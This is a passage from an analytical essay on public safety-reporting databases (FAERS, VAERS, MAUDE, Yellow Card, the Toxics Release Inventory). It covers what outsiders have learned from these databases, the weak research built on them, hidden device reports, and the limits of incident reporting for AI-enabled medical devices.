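The best-known outside users of FAERS worked at the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American nonprofit whose QuarterWatch project analysed new reports as the FDA released them. In May 2008, ISMP said that varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking, had accounted for more reports of serious injury in the last quarter of 2007 than any other prescription drug. The reports included blackouts and accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration banned pilots from taking varenicline the same month. The FDA, which had already warned about suicidal thoughts, required a boxed warning, its most prominent type, on the label in 2009.

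In 2016, a randomised trial of about 8,000 smokers found no significant increase in serious psychiatric side effects compared with a placebo or nicotine patches, and the FDA removed the boxed warning. The manufacturers paid for the trial, but the FDA had required it and reviewed the results. The trial was too small to determine the risk of very rare outcomes such as suicide, and it was not designed to test the reports of blackouts. Still, this better evidence did not confirm the main psychiatric concern, even though outsiders had found a striking pattern and authorities had acted on it. Because smoking is so dangerous, the warning may itself have led to deaths by discouraging people from taking a drug that helps them quit.

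A later finding from an ISMP scientist held up better. In 2014, Moore, Glenmullen and Mattison searched ten years of serious adverse event reports for compulsive gambling, shopping and sexual behaviour. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease stood out, as doctors would have expected, and so did the antipsychotic aripiprazole, though less strongly. The FDA warned about compulsive behaviour with aripiprazole in 2016, and a study of insurance records the next year also found a higher risk of gambling disorder among people taking it. Individual case reports already existed, but the public database helped show that they were part of a wider pattern.

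Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist in Grenoble and a leading critic of careless FAERS research, gives pioglitazone as an example of the method working. According to Retraction Watch, a disproportionality analysis found a possible link between this diabetes drug and bladder cancer, later studies supported it, and the label changed. But the FDA had already announced a review in 2010, before the best-known FAERS analysis appeared, because of interim results from a study of diabetic patients. That study's final results, in 2015, showed no statistically significant increase in bladder cancer, while a large British study in 2016 did find an increase. Pioglitazone is therefore a reasonable example of how a database can add to a suspicion without settling it.

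Khouri estimates that 60 to 70 percent of changes to drug labels after a drug goes on sale come from databases like FAERS. Regulators and companies use those databases too, so the estimate is weak evidence of what outsiders have learned. The FDA publishes a list of potential signals every quarter and keeps each one under review until it acts or decides it doesn't need to, according to its *Archived Quarterly Reports*.

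In a 2022 *BMJ* study, Dhodapkar and colleagues followed up 603 of these signals, which the FDA had listed from 2008 to 2019. The FDA had resolved about 70 percent of them, and nearly 80 percent of those had led to regulatory action, usually a change to the label. A little over half of all the signals had therefore led to action, but this doesn't mean they were all confirmed. Among signals from 2014 and 2015, which the team examined more closely, fewer than a third of the regulatory actions had support from a relevant published study. FDA staff had also screened the signals before listing them, so one can't expect half of the signals in academic papers to lead to action.

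### Testing vaccine signals in known populations

Vaccine safety research divides the work more clearly. Spontaneous reports suggest a possible harm, and researchers then test for it in health records that show who received the vaccine, who didn't and who fell ill.

In 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides inside another. Infants had received around 1.5 million doses, and the CDC calculated that about 14 to 16 would develop the condition by chance in the week after vaccination. Because VAERS misses many cases, it was worrying that the reports alone already matched the number expected by chance. Most of the infants had also fallen ill within a week of a dose, usually the first.

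The CDC recommended suspending use of the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October, when early results from controlled studies were available. In one of these studies, published in 2001, Kramarz and colleagues used the records of about 463,000 children in managed care organisations to estimate how much the vaccine raised the risk of intussusception, which they could not have calculated from VAERS reports. The risk was about 30 times higher than normal from three to seven days after the first dose, which came to one extra case for roughly every 11,000 vaccinated children.

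The second example is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Doctors in Israel and the US military noticed cases in young men in early 2021, and reports accumulated in VAERS. CDC scientists and their colleagues, led by Oster, later read the records for 1,991 VAERS reports of myocarditis from the first nine months of vaccination and found that 1,626 met their definition of the disease.

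Klein and colleagues tested the signal in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of health systems that links vaccination records to diagnoses. They compared people in the first three weeks after an mRNA dose with similar people vaccinated earlier. Among those aged 12 to 39, myocarditis or pericarditis, a related inflammation, was nearly ten times as common in the first week, or about six extra cases per million doses. Most of the patients were male, and the risk was much higher than average for teenage boys after the second dose. The FDA had added a warning in June 2021.

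Government scientists and their partners did most of the work in both cases, and they could obtain medical records that outsiders could not. The public version of VAERS mattered less, because anyone can use it to spot a possible vaccine side effect but not to test whether the vaccine was the cause.

People who skip the test often use VAERS to count deaths. Suppose 10 million people receive a vaccine, and people of their age and health have a 1 percent chance of dying in any year. About 1,900 of them will die within a week of the injection even if it has no effect on their health. Professionals who gave COVID-19 vaccines had to report such deaths regardless of cause, and the first people vaccinated were often the oldest and sickest, so a large number of reported deaths was inevitable.

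Campaigners have nonetheless treated the counts as deaths that the vaccines caused. Retraction Watch notes that vaccine opponents have published papers based on VAERS and that journals have often retracted them. In 2025, news outlets reported that Trump administration officials planned to use VAERS data to link COVID-19 vaccines to at least 25 deaths of children. Raw reports can't establish or rule out that link for any of the children, but they are a reason to investigate. VAERS reports helped to reveal a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and investigators confirmed it by examining the patients' symptoms, blood tests and timing.

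### Six hundred papers a year

According to Retraction Watch, researchers published about 100 papers in 2021 that searched FAERS for safety signals. They published about 600 in 2024 and had passed that number for 2025 by September. Neither the danger of drugs nor the number of important side effects found grew sixfold between 2021 and 2024.

Many of the papers follow a template. Researchers test one drug against every kind of event in the database and list the associations that pass a statistical threshold. If they test a harmless drug against 2,000 kinds of event, and each has a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass, though the real number depends on how many events have enough reports. The biases that Fusaroli and colleagues describe will add more. The researchers then have enough "signals" for a paper, even though the drug is harmless.

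Khouri also found that many papers run several versions of the test that largely repeat one another, and that many have no research question. One paper reported pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the lungs, as a possible side effect of sildenafil. Doctors prescribe sildenafil for pulmonary hypertension, so the disease appears in the reports because the patients already had it. This is the same mistake as blaming insulin for strokes in people with diabetes, but easier to spot.

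In *The Rising Misuse of Pharmacovigilance Reporting Systems* (2025), Khouri and his colleagues attribute part of the increase to user-friendly public dashboards, which they argue led to a large amount of weak research. They say some of it is hard to distinguish from the output of paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale. Matt Spick, a data analyst at the University of Surrey, thinks generative AI has made such papers easier to produce. He and his colleagues found suspicious publishing patterns among papers that use five open health databases, including FAERS. These patterns don't prove that any particular paper came from a mill, because academics who need publications have good reasons to choose free data and a quick method on their own.

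The harm is difficult to measure. Khouri worries that patients will stop taking drugs they need and that other researchers will waste money testing meaningless signals. Both are plausible, but there is little evidence that these papers have done either. The burden on journals is easier to see. *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 FAERS studies of this kind in 2024, nearly 60 percent of its output, while rejecting more than 80 percent of those it received. In late July 2025, it stopped considering such studies, including those based on similar databases, unless its editors had invited them.

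Since May 2025, the publisher Frontiers has applied a narrower rule, which requires studies of public health datasets to include validation with independent data. *Frontiers in Pharmacology* has rejected 739 FAERS submissions since July 2024, and it published only nine after updating its guidelines in 2025. The rule resembles the two-stage design for vaccines, because an author has to check a suspicion against a second source before presenting it as a finding. Many outsiders cannot do this, because they can download FAERS for free but have no hospital or insurance records.

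Reporting guidelines are a milder remedy. In 2024, an international group of specialists published READUS-PV, a checklist for disproportionality studies. Its items include why the researchers did the study, how they defined the drug and the event, and what could have biased the result. A checklist makes a bad study easier to recognise, but someone can complete every item without having a worthwhile research question. Retractions don't help much either. When Retraction Watch wrote about the flood of FAERS papers, journals had retracted only two, one over authorship and one in a clean-up of suspected paper-mill activity. Khouri explains that most of the papers contain no fraud, since the numbers they report are in the database.

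A commenter who identified himself as Wei Liu of Zhengzhou University, one of the researchers whose output Retraction Watch examined, defended open access. He said that FAERS has scientific value and that journals should review papers based on it more strictly instead of banning them. He wanted reviewers to look for a clear question, enough reports and a comparison with the existing label. Another commenter said a doctor should first see the same problem in several patients, then check whether the database shows it too, and then encourage a proper study if the link is biologically plausible.

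I would add the obvious point that the flood is a problem with papers more than with data.

Editors can reject worthless papers while the database stays open, and closing it would also have kept out ISMP's scientists. Outsiders need the records to identify real risks and to rebut false alarms. Someone checking a viral claim about vaccine deaths has to be able to read the reports behind it.

### Faster publication in the US

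The FDA moved towards more openness on March 11, 2026, when it launched the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which shows reports in real time instead of every quarter. The agency expects fewer freedom of information requests, since people will no longer need to ask for reports that haven't yet had their quarterly release. It had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, at a cost of about $37 million a year, and expects the new system to save about $120 million over five years. It planned to add the remaining databases, including the one for medical devices, by the end of May.

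According to an FDA note, AEMS will display VAERS data, and the agency still manages VAERS with the CDC. Yet the FDA also lists VAERS among the systems that AEMS replaces, and CIDRAP repeats this in its headline, *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*.

Before AEMS, researchers who wanted the full records had to download and process large quarterly files. Faster access should help most with new drugs, for which three months is a long time to wait for a warning. It could also speed up stimulated reporting, in which a news story prompts more reports, because journalists can now see the increase within days and write a second story about it.

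Lakhan's paper is an early example of how quickly people can now publish. He exported the data on launch day, and the journal published his analysis three weeks later. He sensibly warns against using report counts to compare drugs' risks. But his list of the ten most-reported products is out of order, since it ranks Dupixent third with 399,921 reports and aspirin sixth with 492,061. Lakhan also notes that the dashboard counts manufacturers' reports as reports from health professionals. The older quarterly files kept the two separate, so they are more informative on this point than the faster dashboard.

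In *FDA AEMS what the real time adverse event dashboard means for litigators*, the law firm Reed Smith expects people to misuse the reports in court and advises defence lawyers to respond with the FDA's disclaimers. The firm defends companies, so it has an interest in this advice, but the disclaimers are correct.

### Britain's withdrawal of Yellow Card downloads

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has reduced public access to its safety data. In 2021, it said that people would be able to download spreadsheets of suspected reactions to COVID-19 vaccines, according to its *Freedom of Information request on the IDAP for all current COVID vaccines* (2022). Man's *Research data supporting "Finding Safety Signals in Sparse Data"* (2026) reports that the agency removed open access to Yellow Card data in May 2025. The public can still look up an online summary for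 each drug.

*Communicating dermatologic drug safety* (Burstein and Maibach, 2026) compared the American and British systems in June 2026, using dapsone, a drug for skin diseases and leprosy. The American system had 4,793 reports and offered downloads and access to individual cases. The British one had 699 and no equivalent download of individual cases. But the British summary was easier to understand. It separated medical reactions from administrative entries and included repeated warnings that a report doesn't prove the drug caused the reaction. The most common reaction it listed was methaemoglobinaemia, a blood disorder that dapsone is known to cause. In the American data, the most common entry listed as a reaction was that the drug didn't work, followed by off-label use.

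The MHRA's public explanation does not address the loss of downloads. Its *What is being reported* says that the new format improves accessibility and gives access to more data than before. That may be true for a patient looking up one medicine, but it doesn't justify stopping researchers from downloading the records.

The MHRA's arguments in an earlier dispute may help explain why it removed the downloads. In *Cheryl Grainger v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2025), a First-tier Tribunal case, a member of the public sought results from a separate project that had followed vaccinated people, including more than 2,500 pregnant women. The MHRA wanted to publish the results in a peer-reviewed journal first. It argued that figures without context could cause unfounded fear and lead people to refuse vaccination, and said it had already had to correct misinformation in 2022. Grainger replied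 that the public was entitled to raw data and that summaries could mislead more. The tribunal dismissed her appeal in March 2025, two months before the Yellow Card change, but the case concerned different data and a planned publication, so it doesn't establish the agency's reason for that change.

The appellant's case showed that the MHRA's concern was reasonable. She cited 1,253 deaths in Yellow Card reports from the first months of COVID-19 vaccination as evidence of danger, without asking how many of those people would have died anyway. The MHRA has warned elsewhere that publicity can prompt reports and that comparing report counts does not show which medicine is safer. But she was already using published totals, and removing the individual records leaves such totals in circulation while making them harder to examine.

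Serious researchers also lose data they could use. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* used public reports from Britain and Canada to compare how much detail consumers, health professionals and drug companies provide. Nobody could repeat the British half of that study using the British summaries that Burstein and Maibach examined, because they don't show how many reports came from each of these groups. Researchers can apply to the MHRA for data by submitting a protocol, which an expert group considers. This should keep out most template papers, but it also means that an outsider who suspects the regulator of missing a hazard needs its permission to examine those data.

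Burstein and Maibach recommend combining American downloads with British explanations, and nothing about either system prevents a warning from appearing next to a download button. Marshall (2026) reports in *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information* that the MHRA plans to use AI to find safety problems earlier and to simplify Yellow Card reporting. The agency's analysis may well improve, but outsiders will have less data to check it with. The drug profiles stayed available for a while through an old link that the agency had left working, and Man used it to download them in December 2025, seven months after the withdrawal.

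## Medical device reports

The FDA also publishes reports about medical devices, from glucose meters to pacemakers. The reporting rules are broader than those for drugs, because hospitals must report as well as manufacturers, and some faults must be reported even if nobody was hurt. For almost twenty years, though, the FDA let manufacturers send millions of reports to a file that the public couldn't see. The public database has received reports on AI-enabled devices since 2010, so it is an early test of whether incident reporting works for AI.

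### What manufacturers and hospitals must report

The database is the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience, or MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes its reporting triggers. A manufacturer must report when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The second trigger covers many near misses, which NHTSA has refused to collect for robotaxis. User mistakes, poor design and poor labelling count too.

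Manufacturers must report an event within 30 days of learning of it, or within five working days if they must act to prevent a serious risk to public health. MedTech Dive notes that the database doesn't show which reports fall under the five-day rule. Other countries have shorter deadlines for deaths. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, manufacturers have 10 days in the European Union and Canada, 15 days in Japan and 24 hours in China.

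US hospitals must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and device-related serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. They don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors and patients may report any device problem, but they don't have to.

Each record has an event type (death, injury, malfunction or other), codes for what went wrong with the device, and a narrative. The FDA does not verify most of this information. As with drugs, the reports alone can't give a failure rate, according to FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*. The number of users is missing, and neither disproportionality analysis nor the move to AEMS supplies it.

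Outsiders can still learn a lot about a new device from the narratives. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* used keywords to sort 6,930 reports on catheters that treat irregular heartbeats with electrical pulses. Some injuries, such as coronary artery spasms and the destruction of red blood cells, formed a pattern distinct from the complications these catheters share with older, heat-based ones. A cardiologist could use these findings to decide which injuries to watch for, but not to tell a patient how likely they are.

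### The reports that the public couldn't see

Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He searched MAUDE for similar cases and found nothing. Yet when he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

In March 2019, *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, from KFF Health News (then Kaiser Health News), reported that the FDA had exempted makers of surgical staplers and some other devices from reporting individual injuries and malfunctions to MAUDE, its public database. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into an internal file, so a surgeon who checked MAUDE saw less than 1 percent of the reports.

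This "alternative summary reporting" began in 2000 to reduce paperwork. Larry Kessler, the former FDA official who proposed it, said that about 15 staff were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many almost identical. Exempt manufacturers instead sent a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, which let reviewers look for new problems and sudden increases. At first, only a few devices were exempt, and the FDA published the list. By 2019, the exemptions had covered about 100 devices, and the agency would not release a full list. Manufacturers had added at least 1.1 million incidents to the file since 2016. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, had never heard of the program.

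Summaries were a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but they didn't need to be secret, since a spreadsheet is easier to publish than thousands of separate forms. In June 2019, the FDA published the files, which contained 5.7 million incidents. The table is based on KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database*.

| Device | Incidents released | Common problems |
|---|---|---|
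| Blood glucose meters | 2.4 million | Wrong messages, loss of power, damage before first use |
| Dental implants | 2.1 million | Poor connection with the bone |
| Breast implants | Nearly 500,000 | Rupture |
| Surgical staplers | More than 66,000 | Failure to fire, malformed staples |

The devices with the most reports are not necessarily the most alarming. About a tenth of Americans have diabetes, and most of them use a glucose meter several times a day, as the FDA pointed out. Surgical staplers account for only about 1 percent of the incidents, but a stapler that fails on a major blood vessel can kill a patient within minutes, and surgeons previously had almost no public record of the problem.

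The files also contained 176 deaths. Two thirds involved older heart valves, for which the exemption covered deaths, but the other 59 should not have been in the files, and only eight of those appeared to have been corrected in later filings. The FDA replied that it routinely contacted manufacturers about such entries and that some were errors. The released data left out the codes for what had happened to patients, so nobody could use the data to look for problems such as cancer among women with breast implants.

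The stapler investigation meets all three tests of useful scrutiny. Surgeons learned something they had not known, although the FDA already had the reports. The FDA's figures confirmed it, and the agency reviewed stapler safety and later regulated staplers more strictly. Lawyers also used the data. One patient sued Covidien, a major stapler maker, alleging that it hid the risks by keeping malfunctions out of MAUDE. Covidien replied that the FDA had invited it to file summaries in 2001, according to KFF Health News.

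Ending an exemption can also distort the public record. Medtronic, which owns Covidien, reported about 1,000 malfunctions and injuries involving staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after losing its exemption. Someone who saw only the MAUDE figures might have mistaken the change in reporting for an elevenfold increase in danger.

### Summaries after 2019

Other exemptions covered injuries that came to light through lawsuits and deaths recorded in medical societies' registries. Makers of pelvic mesh could file one public "injury" report and attach a spreadsheet, which only the FDA received, listing up to 1,175 injuries. Edwards Lifesciences reported more than 1,800 deaths of patients with its Sapien 3 heart valve in summaries from 2016 onwards. The company said this prevented several sources from reporting the same death. Duplicates can inflate a count, but a reader who doesn't know about the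 attachment will undercount by much more.

The FDA also set up a program that let manufacturers summarise malfunctions for 87 percent of device types. These summaries are public, but each is a single MAUDE record with a note of how many events it represents. Anyone who counts records without reading the notes will get the wrong total.

Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing*, reports on a new study in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The study found that manufacturers had increasingly relied on summary reports, some under exemptions that the FDA had never made public. In 38 percent of the summary reports, manufacturers listed the device problem as insufficient information. Another 11 percent were wrongly labeled as covering a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. That is a small number for a database that receives more than a million reports a year,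 but hidden events could matter a lot for a single device, as they did for staplers.

### What the Implant Files could compare

The Implant Files, a project of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in November 2018, involved more than 250 journalists in 36 countries. In American medical device reports for 2008 to 2017, they counted more than 1.7 million injuries and nearly 83,000 deaths with a suspected link to a device. These figures count reported harm and do not establish how much of it the devices caused.

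These reports also can't show whether American devices are more dangerous than those elsewhere. Germany's regulator recorded 184 deaths associated with device incidents from 2005 to 2015, according to *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*. That is about 17 a year, compared with roughly 8,300 in the US, which has four times as many people. Per person, Americans reported more than 100 times as many deaths. Both countries use many of the same implants, so nearly all of this gap must come from differences in reporting.

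Recalls are easier to compare, because a regulator or manufacturer announces them for a named product on a known date. The journalists found devices that stayed on sale in some countries after other countries had withdrawn them. They could show this without knowing how many patients each device had harmed.

### Deaths filed as something else

ICIJ also found reports that described a patient's death but that the sender had filed as an injury or malfunction. Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, measured how common this was. They searched MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms such as "patient died" and "patient expired". The search picked out 290,141 reports, of which 151,145 were in the death category. The researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 of the others and found that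 23 percent did involve a death. Applied to all the others, this gives about 31,552 deaths in the wrong place, so the share of all deaths that were filed elsewhere is:

31,552 / (31,552 + 151,145) ≈ 17%

Several accounts mix up the two percentages. According to ICIJ's *Medical device-related deaths being ‘miscategorized’ in key US database, study finds*, 23 percent of reports about patients who died were in another category, and the German paper gives the share as "nearly one-quarter". The correct figure in both cases is 17 percent.

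Not all of these classifications were mistakes. A report belongs in the death category if the device may have contributed to the death or if the cause is unknown. If a pump's screen fails and its user dies of an unrelated cancer, "malfunction" may be correct. The FDA objected that many of the reports concerned high-risk devices, whose users are often very ill. An earlier audit, CTSNet's *Miscategorization of Deaths in the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that 17.5 percent of deaths for the Sapien 3 valve and 24.7 percent for MitraClip, another heart implant, were filed in other categories. Both devices treat people with serious heart disease, so the FDA's objection could apply to these figures too.

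The category matters because the FDA manually reviews every report of a death but doesn't have the staff to review most of the others. If a company files a death as a malfunction, FDA staff are much less likely to read the narrative.

### Late reports

Other researchers checked whether manufacturers met the 30-day deadline. Their 2025 study in the *BMJ* covered 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report. Of the reports, 71 percent arrived on time, 4.5 percent arrived after 31 to 180 days, 9.1 percent arrived after more than 180 days, and 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates.

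BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, puts the number of reports that missed the deadline at over 1.2 million. That figure includes 685,094 reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. Of the reports with valid dates, 600,497 (16 percent) were late. The table divides the late reports by type, and its percentages are of a total that includes undated reports.

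| Event type | Reports | Shown to be late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Manufacturers were quicker to report deaths, but slower to report on high-risk devices. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4 percent of those on the highest-risk class of devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent of those on the lowest-risk class. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports, so most companies can evidently meet the deadline.

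BD, which makes infusion pumps, was among the companies with the most late reports. It told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an FDA inspection in 2020, not from customer complaints that it had held back. If so, some late reports came from a company correcting its earlier underreporting. Filing late is better than never filing, but doctors and patients didn't have the information when the pumps failed.

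In 2021, Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators because foam inside them was breaking down. According to MedTech Dive, reporters at the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica discovered that the company had thousands of reports on file by the time it told the FDA. Until Philips submitted those reports, outsiders could not have found the hazard in MAUDE.

The *BMJ* researchers want the FDA to send warning letters, require the date on which the manufacturer learned of the event, and consider publishing a list of companies with many late reports. The list would take little work to produce, and an outsider could already compile much of it from MAUDE. But manufacturers themselves supply the date they learned of an event, so stricter enforcement would also give them a reason to record a later one.

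### Few reports on AI-enabled devices

By August 2024, the FDA had authorised 950 devices that use AI or machine learning. Babic and colleagues took 823 of those cleared from 2010 to 2023 and linked them to 943 reports. The reports were heavily concentrated. One machine that identifies microbes, from bioMérieux, accounted for 319 reports, and a glucose meter with a phone app, from DarioHealth, for 275. Together, that is 63 percent. (Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 percent of the reports, but this can't be right, because in their own breakdown the top four product types account for only 82 percent.)

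They caution that these two products aren't necessarily worse than the rest. Their makers may simply have been more diligent about reporting, and nobody knows how often people used each device. The WAVE platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. That failure is potentially far more serious than the problems in many of the glucose meter reports, one of which concerned a user with expired test strips.

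Other studies also found few reports. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports on stand-alone medical software from 2015 to 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 5.2 percent of AI devices cleared by the FDA up to July 2023 had any reported adverse event, while manufacturers had recalled 5.8 percent. One would normally expect many more devices to have a report than a recall, even though a manufacturer can find a fault in its own tests and recall a device before anyone is hurt.

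The low numbers could mean that the devices are safe, since some of them only help a doctor who also examines the patient. There is too little other evidence to tell whether they are safe. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices that researchers had tested for effects on outcomes such as death or illness.

### Errors that a single report can't show

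The reports that do exist often contain little information about AI. All 943 lacked the location of the event, and 32 percent lacked its date, compared with 22 percent for devices in general. Both reports in the death category concerned DarioHealth users whose deaths, according to the narratives, were unrelated to the meter. These two reports are the opposite of the errors that Lalani and colleagues found.

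In another case, a HeartFlow heart scan analysis missed disease in a patient who later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. HeartFlow traced the mistake to a human analyst, not its software, so Babic and colleagues think "injury" was the wrong category. But the FDA's rules cover human error as well as broken equipment, so the category seems right. However, the form has no reliable way to separate a mistake by the software from a mistake by a person working with it. That distinction matters because an earlier study by Lyell and colleagues found that user errors with such devices were especially likely to cause harm.

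The problem codes are also poorly suited to AI. Most of them describe physical failures, such as breaks, leaks and flat batteries. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into the codes' 27 top-level categories, only one of which specifically covers software, including AI. In FDA counts from June to October 2026, 13,293 reports carried a code meaning that no suitable code was available, more than the 10,231 marked "Computer Software Problem". The most common code, for incorrect or imprecise results, appeared in 250,506 reports. It could cover both an AI system's wrong diagnosis and a faulty reading from an ordinary glucose meter.

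The hardest problem is that some AI errors are visible only across many patients, and better codes would not solve it. Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This doesn't show that the device malfunctioned, because if its estimates are accurate, about one in five such patients will be healthy. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high, but no single case would prove it.

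Poor performance in one group of patients is just as hard to see. Suppose a skin cancer tool checks 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 90 | 10 |
| Cancers found | 81 | 6 |
| Cancers missed | 9 | 4 |
| Share missed | 10% | 40% |

The tool is four times as likely to miss a cancer in a patient with darker skin as in one with lighter skin. But even if doctors discovered and reported all 13 missed cancers, most of the reports would be about patients with lighter skin. Each would describe an ordinary false negative, which no screening test can avoid entirely. To find the problem, an outsider would need to know each patient's skin colour and how many cancers the tool had found in each group, and MAUDE doesn't include either.

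A tool can also be so unhelpful that doctors stop looking at it. They may then have no injury or malfunction to report, and the manufacturer may never hear that its product failed.

### Proposed changes to the form

Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to add regular updates on how a device performs and where people use it, possibly every three months. These would address errors that individual reports miss:

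| Problem | What happens | What manufacturers would report |
|---|---|---|
| Concept drift | The link between patients' characteristics and the disease changes | Major changes to the training data or conditions of use |
| Covariate shift | The mix of patients changes | Known changes in who the patients are |
| Instability | Very similar patients get very different results | Results of comparing similar patients |
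| Uneven performance | Error rates are higher in some groups | Performance by demographic group |

This is a better approach than adding more boxes to the incident form, but it depends on what manufacturers know. A hospital may start using a triage tool in intensive care without telling the company. To measure error rates, the company also needs to learn, perhaps months later, which patients had the disease. Records from routine care could supply that information, and an editorial published with the *BMJ* study on late reports calls for using them in active surveillance. Vaccine researchers already use linked health records to test suspicions from VAERS.

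Babic and colleagues also suggest that an independent party should investigate serious injuries and deaths before companies file reports. That would make the classifications more reliable, but it would delay reports that are often late already. NHTSA rejected a similar idea for crash reports because of the delay. A manufacturer could instead file on time and correct the report after an investigation.

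Software could catch some of the errors sooner. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026) used language models to read the narratives, a task that Babic and colleagues had thought was not yet feasible on a large scale. The models assigned new event types and problem codes without access to the manufacturers' choices. The FDA could run a similar check when a report arrives, and ask the company why it filed the report as a malfunction if the narrative mentions a death.

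Another proposal is a standard label, like the nutrition label on food, that lists the groups on which the manufacturer trained and tested the device. If a hospital in California sees that a company tested its tool only on middle-aged white men in New York, it has good reason to check how well the tool works for its own patients. A label can't show that performance has since worsened, so the regular updates would still be necessary.

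Babic and colleagues point out that MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device, but their proposed updates don't add this figure. For AI software that runs on a company's own servers, it should be among the easiest figures to provide, because the company can count every scan the software analyses.

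## The US Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) shows how many pounds of each listed chemical a factory, mine or power plant releases in a year. Most of the pollution in the TRI is routine and legal, whereas crash and device reports usually describe something that went wrong. The inventory has existed long enough that researchers have been able to test whether publishing it affected share prices, house prices and pollution.

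Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory after two accidents. In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released 40 metric tons of methyl isocyanate, which killed an estimated 2,000 people and injured 100,000. Shortly afterwards, a pesticide release in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital. Lori Snyder recounts this history in a paper in *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), the proceedings of an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) workshop. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 required plants to report their releases every year and the EPA to publish them for each site and chemical.

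### Which plants report, and where their numbers come from

A plant must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and handles enough of a listed chemical. The law first covered only manufacturers, but the EPA later added mines, power plants that burn coal or oil, hazardous waste sites and some others. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year if the plant makes or processes the chemical and 10,000 pounds if it uses it in another way, such as to clean machinery. Some chemicals that persist in the environment have much lower thresholds. In 2001, the EPA cut the threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100, according to the Mercatus Center.

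Whether a plant must report a chemical therefore depends on how much it uses, not how much it releases. A workshop that buys 9,000 pounds of cleaning solvent and lets all of it evaporate doesn't have to report, while a factory that processes 30,000 pounds of the same solvent and loses 5 pounds does. For each chemical above the threshold, the plant lists how many pounds it released to air, water and land, injected underground, and sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal.

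The law doesn't require plants to install monitors to measure these amounts, and many plants estimate them instead. One common method is subtraction. If a plant buys 1 million pounds of a solvent and calculates that 980,000 pounds ended up in its products or its treatment system, it reports the other 20,000 pounds as released. If the 980,000 figure is off by as much as 1 percent, the true release could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 30,000 pounds. A change of method can also lower a plant's reported releases when its actual releases haven't fallen.

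*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) found many errors in the early data. Some plants had the wrong address, and some reported totals smaller than the sum of their parts. Companies kept revising old reports, and the government's quality surveys covered only about 50 plants. Researchers widely regard the figures for 1987, the first year, as unreliable.

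### How investors and home buyers reacted

The 1987 figures were nonetheless the ones that made news. The EPA published them in June 1989, and James Hamilton, then at Duke University, studied the reaction in a 1995 paper, *Pollution as News*. The more pollution a company reported, the more likely newspapers and magazines were to write about it. Hamilton also examined the shares of 436 listed companies with an event study, which compares a share's return on a given day with the return one would expect from the market's movement:

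abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market. On the day of publication, the average company lost $4.1 million more in value than the market's movement would explain. If this estimate is right, even professional investors had not known how much these companies polluted.

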